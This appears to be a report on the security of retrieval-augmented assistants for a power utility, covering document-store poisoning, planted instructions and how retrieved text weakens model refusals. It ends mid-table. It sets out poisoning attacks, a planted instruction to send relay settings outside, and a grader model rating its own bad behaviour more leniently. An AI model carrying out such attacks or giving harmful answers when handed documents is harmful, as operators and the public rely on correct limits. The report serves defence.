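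A model can also learn to cope with distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained one on examples chosen to be especially misleading, which raised its accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with training on ordinary retrieved passages.

An operator can also tell the assistant to abstain when the evidence is weak, but frequent abstention does not guarantee reliable answers. The legal tool Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or gave no supporting source on 62% of questions, and still hallucinated on more than one in six.

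### The model misuses the passage

The model may misread a passage even when it retrieves the right one. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 28% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 49% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 61% of those from Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, and in one case it presented the defendant's statement as the court's view. The outage assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it reported the limit a contractor had asked for as the one the operator had approved.

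An and colleagues found that models often added their own knowledge when told to use only the retrieved text. They also tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on extracting answers from Wikipedia paragraphs. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 77.8% right, and the worst got 42.5%.

Checking each claim against the passage it cites, by hand or with a second model, can catch invented and misread statements, but not a faithful answer from the wrong passage. In the Dutch grid-code test, plain RAG scored 0.98 out of 1 for consistency with the retrieved passages, although those passages contained the necessary information for only 10% of the questions.

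Magesh and colleagues warn that checking by hand can cancel out the time the tool saves. The tool can also omit the citation that most needs checking. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because the software removed links to cases that were no longer valid. A reviewer using the outage assistant should therefore treat any limit without a citation as unverified, and check that any cited revision is still in force.

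## How can the document store be attacked?

An attacker who can add text to the document store can change the outage assistant's answers without touching the model. If the attacker forges a procedure, reviewers who check the assistant's citation will find the same wrong limit there and take it as confirmation. Even without the ability to add text, an attacker may be able to extract documents they aren't authorised to see by asking the assistant questions.

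### What a planted text has to do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what it takes to control the answer to a chosen question. Their attacker can add a few texts to the store but cannot read it or query the model. The attacker picks a target question *Q* and a false answer *R*. Each planted text *P* must then meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** *P* is among the top *k* passages that the search returns for *Q*.
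- **Generation:** *G*(*Q*, *P*) = *R*, meaning that the model *G* gives the false answer when *P* is the only passage it reads.

One part of each planted text resembles the question, and the other part supports the false answer. The attacker tests each text on its own because they don't know which other passages the search will return.

The researchers took 100 general-knowledge questions from each of three public datasets. They planted five texts for each question, and each search returned five passages. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% of those from HotpotQA and 91% of those from MS MARCO. Across all eight models, which date from 2023 or earlier, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The paper's summary figure is 90% success with five texts planted among millions.

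Attacks that meet only one condition work less reliably. On Natural Questions, texts that only resembled the question reached the model every time but succeeded in 3% of cases. Texts that only contained the false claim succeeded in 69%, because the search returned only about half of them.

### Why a few texts are enough

The store for Natural Questions held about 2.7 million texts, so the five planted ones made up fewer than two in a million. But the model receives only the top five search results, and the planted texts filled 96% of those places on average.

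The same arithmetic applies to line 7. To reach the model, a forged revision that gives the limit as 1,000 amperes only has to score above 0.70, the lowest score among the three retrieved passages. Adding a million documents about other subjects would not make this harder.

PoisonedRAG was less successful when the retriever returned more than five passages, because genuine passages then diluted the five planted ones. This suggests that an attacker needs to outnumber the genuine passages, but five forgeries about one power line might attract attention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore allowed only one planted text per question in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their attack, CorruptRAG, this text presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as its replacement.

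CorruptRAG succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases on four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o-mini. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded in 52% to 83%. CorruptRAG's success rate changed little when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five. A utility's store contains many genuine notices that one limit has replaced another, so a forged one would not look unusual.

Newer models may resist these attacks better, but Ahmed and colleagues' test of outdated guidance gives reason to doubt it. GPT-5.5 usually abandoned its correct medical answers when given old documents, even though those documents were not written to mislead.

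Attackers can also seek effects beyond a single known question, such as changing the answers to future questions that they cannot list in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies and found such broad attacks in 31 of the 64 attack studies. Only two of the 56 defence studies protected against them. Some planted texts make the model refuse legitimate questions instead of answering them wrongly, which could delay an operator in an emergency.

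### False facts and embedded instructions

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG plant false facts in the document store, exploiting the developer's instruction that the model answer from the documents. Indirect prompt injection plants an instruction instead, and exploits the model's failure to separate data from commands. In *Securing RAG*, Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025) warn that injection is especially dangerous when the model can call other software, as the outage assistant can.

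A false limit in a maintenance manual is harder to spot than an instruction to an AI system, because it looks like any other limit. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to detect both kinds of planted text. It caught 95% of the instructions, which cut their success rate to 6%. It caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, which plant false facts, and these still succeeded in 92% to 94% of cases. In that test it also wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless material. A warning in the prompt reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 78% to 63% but barely affected that of the false facts.

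In principle, adversarial training could stop a model from following instructions embedded in documents, if developers train it on such documents until it treats the instructions as information. The training cannot teach the model the true limit of line 7. At best, it could make the model more cautious when passages contradict each other.

RLHF could teach the model to refuse a planted instruction with a plainly harmful purpose, and to point out conflicts between documents. But people who compare answers would probably prefer one that quotes the forged procedure accurately, unless they already knew the correct limit. Retrieval stops neither attack, although it may help expose the contradiction if it also returns the genuine procedure.

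### Who can write to the utility's store?

Ward and Harguess (2025), in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe three kinds of people who can get bad text into a store. Outsiders use upload forms and other public entry points. Malicious insiders can act faster, because they already have access and know the system. Well-meaning employees may also upload a compromised document without checking it. For the outage assistant, the routes might look like this:

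| Source | Who can write to it | How false text could enter | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures and manuals | Engineers with editing rights; manufacturers | An insider changes a limit, or someone uploads a manual from an unofficial website | Accept only files from the official document-control system |
| Outage requests and tickets | Any company that can file one | A free-text note contains an instruction or a false limit | Treat every statement as the sender's claim |
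| Vendor bulletins | Suppliers, and anyone who can impersonate them | A fake bulletin announces a new setting | Confirm it through a known contact before an engineer approves it |
| Incident and outage logs | Shift staff, contractors and possibly the assistant | A false entry describes an unsafe action as routine | Use as history, never as authority for a limit |

Text can also move from one of these sources to another. After an outage ends, the request may enter the document store as a record of a past outage, along with the outside company's note. Even if the note had no effect on the original request, it could influence a similar request a year later.

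If the utility stores the assistant's own reports with the outage records, the assistant may also retrieve its past mistakes as evidence. Xu and colleagues describe similar attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to affect its plans and actions in later sessions.

### Controlling what enters the store

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both depend on someone adding text to the document store, so controlling what gets added addresses the cause. A utility can restrict who may change each collection, require a second person to approve new procedures, and keep tickets in a separate index that the assistant never searches for operating limits.

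Provenance records show where a document came from and who changed it. A digital signature can prove that a manual came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since. A signed manual can still give the wrong limit, because the manufacturer may have made a mistake or an authorised engineer may have signed a false version.

Researchers have studied defences at this stage much less than at later ones. Xu and colleagues classified 42 of the attack studies as poisoning the store before retrieval, but only four of the defence studies as protecting or repairing the store. Two deal with provenance, and the other two trace bad answers after they occur. There is therefore no good general figure for how much write control reduces attack success.

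The main drawback of requiring approval is delay rather than reduced accuracy. An urgent, genuine bulletin has to wait, and the assistant may repeat the old setting in the meantime. The utility needs a fast approval route for safety notices, and it needs to protect that route too, because an attacker would mark a forgery as urgent.

### Filtering the search results

Simple defences do little to stop PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues reworded each question before searching so that the planted texts would match it less closely, but this only reduced the attack's success on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect. A filter for unnatural language could not remove the planted texts without also rejecting many genuine ones, because a language model had written the false claims fluently.

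Reranking looked much more promising. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) retrieved 100 passages and used a reranker to choose the best five. They had trained the reranker on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks. The table shows the attack success rates for 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five planted texts per question and Llama 3 8B writing the answers.

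| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, version rewritten by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, refined against the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

When there was no attack, the reranker raised the share of correct answers from 33.4% to 37.4%. Its protection against attacks depended partly on the researchers adding the question to every candidate passage before reranking. Planted texts often repeat the question's wording to rank highly, and this step removed that advantage. An operator who installs a reranker without this step may not get the same protection.

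The last two rows show the results of an attack the researchers designed to work against rerankers. In the first version, the attacker had no access to the reranker and used a language model to write coherent passages of the kind that rerankers tend to favour. In the refined version, the attacker could see the reranker's scores and internal parameters, and used them to change about 1% of the characters. An attacker could realistically have this access if the utility uses a publicly available reranker. Even with a single planted text per question, the refined attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO.

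The adaptive attack shows that the reranker mainly stops texts that were not designed to evade it. A static test with PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG would have made it look like a strong defence.

### Answering from isolated passages

If planted texts are in the minority, the model might follow the genuine passages instead. When Zhang and colleagues added extra correct texts to the model's input, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. When the model reads all the texts together, one that calls the others outdated can evidently influence the answer more than they do.

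RobustRAG prevents this by keeping the passages apart. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a version that works in three steps:

1. The software divides the retrieved passages into small groups, and the model answers the question separately from each group.
2. The software counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones.
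3. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose that seven of ten passages each lead to the right answer on their own. An attacker who replaces one passage leaves at least six votes for the right answer and can add only one for a false answer, whatever the planted text contains. For some questions, the researchers can issue a certificate, which is a proof that the final answer will still be right. They obtain it by checking every combination of keywords that the attacker could produce.

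On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certificate for 38%. Plain RAG answered 69% correctly and had no certificates. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system, which makes it stronger than any result from testing against known attacks. But it covers only a fixed number of malicious passages, usually one in ten in these tests, and the method needs more useful passages than malicious ones. It does not protect against accidental errors in the documents, and the 38% figure applies only to that set of questions.

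Infrastructure documents often cannot meet this last requirement. The current limit for line 7 may appear in only one procedure. If the search returns that procedure, the outdated revision and a forgery, the answers are 800, 950 and 1,000 amperes, and none has a majority. Copying the procedure ten times would create a majority, but every copy would be wrong if someone had altered the original.

### Checking passages against the model's own knowledge

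*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) filters retrieved passages in two steps. The software first compares the passages' embeddings and removes groups that are suspiciously similar, because texts written for the same attack tend to resemble each other. The language model then generates information about the question from its training alone, compares this with the remaining passages and discards those that seem malicious or irrelevant.

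They tested their system against RobustRAG with Mistral-Nemo, a small model from 2024, and one PoisonedRAG text per question.

| Question set | Attack success, plain RAG | Attack success, RobustRAG | Attack success, TrustRAG | Accuracy without attack, plain RAG | Accuracy without attack, RobustRAG | Accuracy without attack, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 27% | 13% | 78% | 54% | 78% |
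| Natural Questions | 51% | 9% | 11% | 69% | 57% | 69% |
| MS MARCO | 43% | 9% | 12% | 82% | 72% | 82% |

RobustRAG lost between 10 and 24 percentage points of accuracy. The loss was largest on HotpotQA, probably because its questions often require facts from several passages, which RobustRAG separates. An engineer who needs to combine a line limit with a weather correction from another manual could have the same problem.

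TrustRAG lost no accuracy in this test, but most of its protection came from what the model had learned in training. On HotpotQA, removing similar passages reduced attack success only from 68% to 54%, and the second check brought it down to 13%. The model could already answer 57% of those questions without any documents. Its training would not have covered the limit for line 7, so the check would have little to compare the forgery with. If a public rule had changed since the model's training, the check could even favour the old rule over the correct new one.

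Yang and colleagues also tested both systems against the attack they had refined against the reranker, with five planted texts per question. RobustRAG reduced the attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%. The planted texts filled most of the five places, so this result is consistent with the certificate. TrustRAG reduced the success rate to 48%, but the researchers had not refined the texts against TrustRAG, and an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

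Both systems also slowed down answers. Answering 100 questions took 3.4 minutes without them, 16.8 minutes with TrustRAG and 25.3 minutes with RobustRAG. RobustRAG's delay of about 15 seconds per question is acceptable when planning next week's outages, but less so during a fault.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a forgery gets through, staff need to find and remove it before it affects other answers. The simplest aid is a log that records each passage the assistant retrieved for an answer, and its version. An investigator can use the log to trace a wrong limit to its source document, then find every other answer that used that document.

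Automated tools can help to find the poisoned texts. RAGForensics uses a language model to identify which texts caused an answer already known to be wrong. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a tool that works before anyone has noticed an error. It calculates which words in the retrieved passages most influence the model, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several passages. This calculation requires access to the model's internal values, which providers of commercial models do not usually give their customers.

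In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of harmless questions. In 81% of attacks, it also identified part of the attacker's false answer, which staff could search for in the store. But TRACE can mistake agreement between genuine documents for an attack. When at least three genuine passages supported the same correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%, although this test used only 17 questions.

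Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only for initial screening, because false alarms outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If staff asked 10,000 questions and planted texts affected ten of them, TRACE would catch about nine attacks and raise about 1,300 false alarms at the rates above. TRACE also looks for repetition across passages, so its tests do not cover a single forged procedure, which is the most plausible attack on the outage assistant.

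### Getting private documents out

An attacker can also use the chat interface to read the store. Ammann and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which seek a particular piece of information, from opportunistic ones, which collect as much as possible and sort through it later. At a utility, a targeted attacker might seek the settings of one protective relay, while an opportunistic one might gradually build a map of the network. Some attacks only establish whether a certain document is in the store, which can be revealing if the document is an incident report.

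The closest measurement from infrastructure comes from a smart-grid experiment by Li, Yang and Sun. A disguised request extracted the whole table of meter data in every test. The table was in the models' instructions rather than a document store, but retrieved passages reach the model through the same input, so there is little reason to expect them to be harder to extract.

That experiment does not show how much of a large store an attacker could recover by asking many separate questions. Xu and colleagues found 16 studies of extraction and related privacy attacks, but these measure leakage in different ways, so their results do not give a general rate.

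The most direct protection is to check the user's permissions before the search, so that forbidden passages never reach the model. If the software instead searches with the assistant's own broad access and relies on the model to withhold forbidden passages, a successful jailbreak can expose everything the assistant can access. Ammann and colleagues add that embeddings need the same protection as the documents, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct the original text from them.

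Permission checks do not stop a planted instruction that relies on an authorised user's permissions. If a reviewer can read relay settings, a malicious note could contain an instruction for the assistant to retrieve them and send them to an outside address. The reviewer's permissions would allow the search, so the utility also has to restrict where the assistant can send data.

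## Does retrieval weaken a model's refusals even when the documents are clean?

Several studies have found that a model that refuses a harmful question on its own may answer it when given a few harmless passages on the same subject. This can happen even when every file in the document store is genuine and unaltered, and the user needs neither a jailbreak nor access to the store. An assistant that answers from approved text may therefore be less safe than the same model working from memory.

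### Eleven models, with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues tested their eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,592 harmful questions covering 16 kinds of harm, including malware, fraud and physical injury. Each model answered first from its own knowledge, then with the five Wikipedia passages that BM25 ranked highest out of about 20 million. When they supplied the passages, the researchers instructed the model to use nothing else. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

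Unsafe answers became much more common with retrieval in eight of the eleven models. For Llama-3-8B, they rose from 0.3% to 9.2% and spread from seven of the 16 categories to all 16. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the passages made almost no difference.

The researchers then checked whether the passages themselves contained harmful answers. Two language models screened each set of five passages, and the researchers counted a set as unsafe only if both models flagged it. They also corrected false alarms by hand. The table shows how often six of the tested models gave unsafe answers.

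| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little, reaching about 1% overall. Gemma-7B also looks stable, but it did worst in the researchers' extraction test, refusing 22% of the harmless questions, and this weakness made it look safe. Zephyr had little safety to lose because its developers had removed the safety training.

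### Where the unsafe answers came from

Unsafe documents were much more dangerous than safe ones, but they were also rare. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and most of those were about malware. For Llama-3-8B, the two groups combine as follows:

(0.947 × 7.9%) + (0.053 × 31.5%) ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

Safe documents therefore accounted for 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points, or about 82% of the unsafe answers. Removing every unsafe passage from the store would lower the rate only to about 7.9%, assuming the affected questions then led to unsafe answers as often as the rest.

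The split depends on how well the two models sorted the passages. A passage counted as unsafe only if both models objected, so some passages that gave partial help may have ended up in the safe group. The 82% is therefore probably a little too high, but only a great many sorting errors could explain a rise from 0.3% to 7.9%.

### Why a harmless passage might matter

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave after receiving safe documents, and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, as when it turned a passage on how police track fleeing cars into advice for the driver. In other cases, it added harmful details from its own knowledge. The researchers give examples of both patterns but no counts.

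An and colleagues' explanation for these patterns is conjecture, because they did not compare models with different training. They "suspect" that refusal training may not carry over to summarising sources, since developers mostly teach models to refuse questions that arrive without documents, which is a different task. They also suspect that relevant text may lead the model to treat the subject as acceptable and answer as helpfully as it can.

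They found that a single passage was enough to change the models' behaviour, and that adding more tended to make it worse. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, also found that one document caused most of the loss of safety. On one set of harmful prompts, access to Wikipedia cut the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-3B from 96% to 68% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 96% to 85%. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised Qwen's rate to 84% but did not help GPT-4o-mini. More accurate searching did not restore the lost refusals.

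In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran the best test of whether the models draw on their own knowledge. They gave eight open models real web pages that ranged from warnings against a harmful act to instructions for it. A language model scored each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with a page of instructions. Pages that argued against the act still raised the average to 2.25, while with pages on unrelated subjects it was 1.72.

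The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the warning pages, so they must have come from the models themselves. When the researchers masked the words specific to the harmful subject but kept the warnings, the models went back to refusing. This is good evidence that a page's topic can lead a model to give out harmful information it already contains, but it does not show why safety training fails to prevent this.

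The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.61.

### Separating the topic from the harmful answer

An and colleagues used whatever passages the search returned, so the relevance of the text and the presence of a harmful answer varied together. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated them by skipping the search and handing documents straight to the model. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

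- **No documents:** the model answers from its own knowledge.
- **Answer present:** the model gets a Wikipedia article that contains all or part of the harmful answer.
- **On topic:** the model gets articles about the same subject, usually three, that do not contain the answer.
- **Random:** the model gets articles about unrelated, harmless subjects such as gardening.

A response counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models gave harmful responses most often when the answer was present and least often with random documents.

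The effect of on-topic documents varied by model. The rates for Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B returned to roughly their no-document levels or fell below them. Phi-4's rate rose slightly from a very low level, and only Qwen2.5-7B's increased clearly. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B refused a question about chemical weapons when it had no documents. When given on-topic articles, it said they did not contain the answer and then offered its own guidance.

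The researchers also measured how often each model answered the harmful question correctly. This rate differs from the harmfulness rate because the classifiers did not flag every correct answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
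| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Qwen's responses became more harmful with on-topic documents, but its accuracy barely rose. Much of the added harmful content was probably dangerous advice on the subject rather than the specific answer the user wanted.

### What the newer benchmark changes

In RAG-Safety-Bench, Indira Saravanan and Fraser confirm that clean documents can make a model less safe, but they found a clear effect in only one of five models. An and colleagues had found that most of their models became much less safe. The studies used different models, questions and classifiers, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked more strictly that their on-topic articles did not contain the answer, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

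The choice of model seems to matter a lot. Nawal and colleagues tested three of the same models with their warning pages, and the results match. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 1.76 to 1.93 and Gemma-3-12B did not rise at all. The larger Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 1.92 to 2.10, so a model's developer is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

The benchmark also suggests that longer inputs alone do not make models less safe, since random articles did less harm than relevant ones. The comparison is imperfect because the articles were not matched for length, and in one printed example the random articles are about a quarter as long as the relevant ones. Nawal and colleagues' results with unrelated pages also suggest that length alone is not responsible. Much longer inputs may have a different effect. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000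 tokens of padding and found that some models refused more often and others less.

When given random documents, models often refused only by replying that the documents lacked the information, so a good result with such documents does not show that a model's safeguards are working. Asked about a way to cause fatal car accidents, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds when it had no documents, but with random articles it replied only that they were about gardening. A refusal of that kind could disappear once someone adds a relevant file to the document store.

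### How far to trust the judges

All of these percentages depend on classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, and the classifiers often disagree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

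The gap was especially wide for cyberattacks, the category closest to an infrastructure operator's concerns. LlamaGuard flagged 24% of responses in this category and WildGuard 22%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 4%. An operator who relied on ShieldGemma alone would have thought the models much safer than an operator who used either of the other classifiers.

An and colleagues used one classifier to judge the answers. It agreed with another in 85% of cases, so the exact figure of 9.2% is uncertain. The increase is more trustworthy, because the same classifier judged both conditions and was not given the retrieved passages. The three classifiers in RAG-Safety-Bench also gave different rates but broadly the same pattern across conditions.

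Retrieved text can also cause errors in the classifiers that many companies use as filters in live systems. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five models as filters on more than 6,000 harmful requests. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages changed the verdict on about 11% of the requests and 8% of the answers. Most of the changes they could check replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. An operator should therefore test a filter on the same combination of question and documents it will receive in use.

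### What this means for an operator

A model's safety score without retrieval is only a partial guide to its safety in a deployed system with retrieval. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Phi-4 was the safest of the five models both with and without documents, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from third safest without documents to least safe when the documents contained the answer.

Retrieval can also make a particular attack less effective. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that would jailbreak Llama-3-8B when added to a harmful question. Most of the jailbreaks they found without retrieval stopped working once the model received documents. Those they developed with documents worked better, but still lost some of their effect because the added text changed which passages the search returned. An operator therefore needs to test the whole system, with its own documents and search.

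"Answer present" is probably the normal condition for the outage assistant. A manual that explains how to set a protective relay may also show how to disable it, and the utility can't delete the manual because engineers need it. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who is asking, which neither the model nor a general-purpose classifier can reliably tell from the question.

The utility could adapt the four conditions by writing harmful questions about its own equipment and asking each one without documents, with the relevant manual, with related manuals and with unrelated files. People who know the equipment should check a sample of the verdicts and record whether the model refused each time for safety reasons or because it lacked information. The utility should repeat the test when it changes the model or adds a new kind of document.

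A test of refusals should include legitimate questions too. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines the opposite problem, in which harmful text among the retrieved passages leads a model to refuse a harmless request. An engineer who needs to bypass a relay for maintenance could lose time to such a refusal.

If the assistant can call tools, testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied seven small open models that could fetch a web page named in a harmful request. When a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal about a third of the time. Fetching a page does little damage, but a written refusal would not undo a change the assistant had already made to an entry in the outage system.

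Developers can reduce the problem by including retrieval in safety training. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained search agents to be both safe and useful. These agents produced more than 90% less harmful output than agents trained only to be useful, and answered ordinary questions about as well. The experiment covered only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser used documents from an infrastructure operator. The newest commercial models in An and colleagues' test date from 2024, and RAG-Safety-Bench tested no commercial models because sending them its questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result shows that a model can keep most of its refusals when given documents. An operator would have to measure, with the provider's permission, whether the latest models do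 the same with a store of relay manuals.

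## What does RLHF teach a model, and which threats does it reduce?

Retrieved documents can weaken a model's refusals, which come largely from preference training. RLHF is the best-known form of this training. A language model trained only to predict text will continue a question in any plausible way. If someone asks it how to disable a protective relay, it might produce instructions, a refusal or a list of similar questions, since all of these follow such questions somewhere in its training text. RLHF makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that people prefer. However, it adds few facts and gives the model no way to check who is asking.

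### From demonstrations to a finished model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This first dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this is much quicker than showing people one pair at a time.

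The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that scores answers instead of writing them. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here *x* is the prompt, "preferred" and "rejected" are the two answers, and *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer to that prompt. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred answer, and log is the natural logarithm. If the preferred answer scores 4 units higher, the predicted probability is 98% and the loss is 0.02. If it scores 4 units lower, the loss is about 4, and training changes the reward model much more.

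In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to increase this quantity:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The policy is the model in training, and the reference is a fixed copy of the model from the demonstration step. E[r(x, y)] is the average score over the prompts *x* and the answers *y* that the policy writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)), where policy(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how large the penalty is for moving away from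 the reference.

The penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange answers that score highly but people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into this step, because RLHF had lowered the model's results on several standard language tests.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. This is simpler, although in its basic form the model learns only from answers already in the dataset, not from new ones it writes during training. With AI-written feedback, another language model picks the better answer, usually according to written principles, and developers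 can use its choices in either RLHF or DPO. This is much cheaper than human labour, but the judge's biases can pass into the new model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 graded records of bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude had produced them.

### Why an unwanted answer becomes rarer but does not vanish

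The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which real training only approximates:

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time and answers it 90% of the time, and that a refusal earns 4 more units of reward than an answer. The odds of a refusal start at 1 to 9. With β = 1, training multiplies them by e⁴, about 55, and they become about 6 to 1. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁸, about 2,981, and the odds become about 331 to 1.

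| β | Refuses | Gives the dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The probability of the dangerous answer never reaches zero, because the formula multiplies its original probability by a positive number. At β = 0.5, a user who sends the same request about 230 times has an even chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, if the model samples each answer independently. A smaller β would make the dangerous answer rarer, but it would also magnify the effect of every mistake in the reward model.

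The calculation applies only to prompts like those used in training. If someone words the request in a way that training did not cover, the refusal rate could be anywhere from about the original 10% to about 99.7%.

### Following instructions

The clearest early benefit of RLHF was that models did what users asked. Contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT was also better at obeying explicit limits, such as a maximum length.

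Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. But the prompts were a poor match for infrastructure work. Nearly half of those used for the rankings were requests for new text, such as a story, and only 2.6% were questions about a supplied document, the kind the outage assistant mainly has to answer.

A model that follows instructions is useful to a reviewer who needs a report in a fixed format. Following instructions does not protect the model by itself, because an attacker can also write instructions.

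### Refusing plainly harmful requests

During InstructGPT's training, contractors put helpfulness ahead of safety when the two conflicted, so the model did not mainly learn to refuse. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

Developers have since trained models to refuse much more reliably. Anthropic tested its models on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and separately on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. It ran each model with and without the Claude.ai system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The tests did not include the extra filters used in normal service.

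| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | Same, with Claude.ai prompt | Needless refusals, no system prompt | Same, with Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
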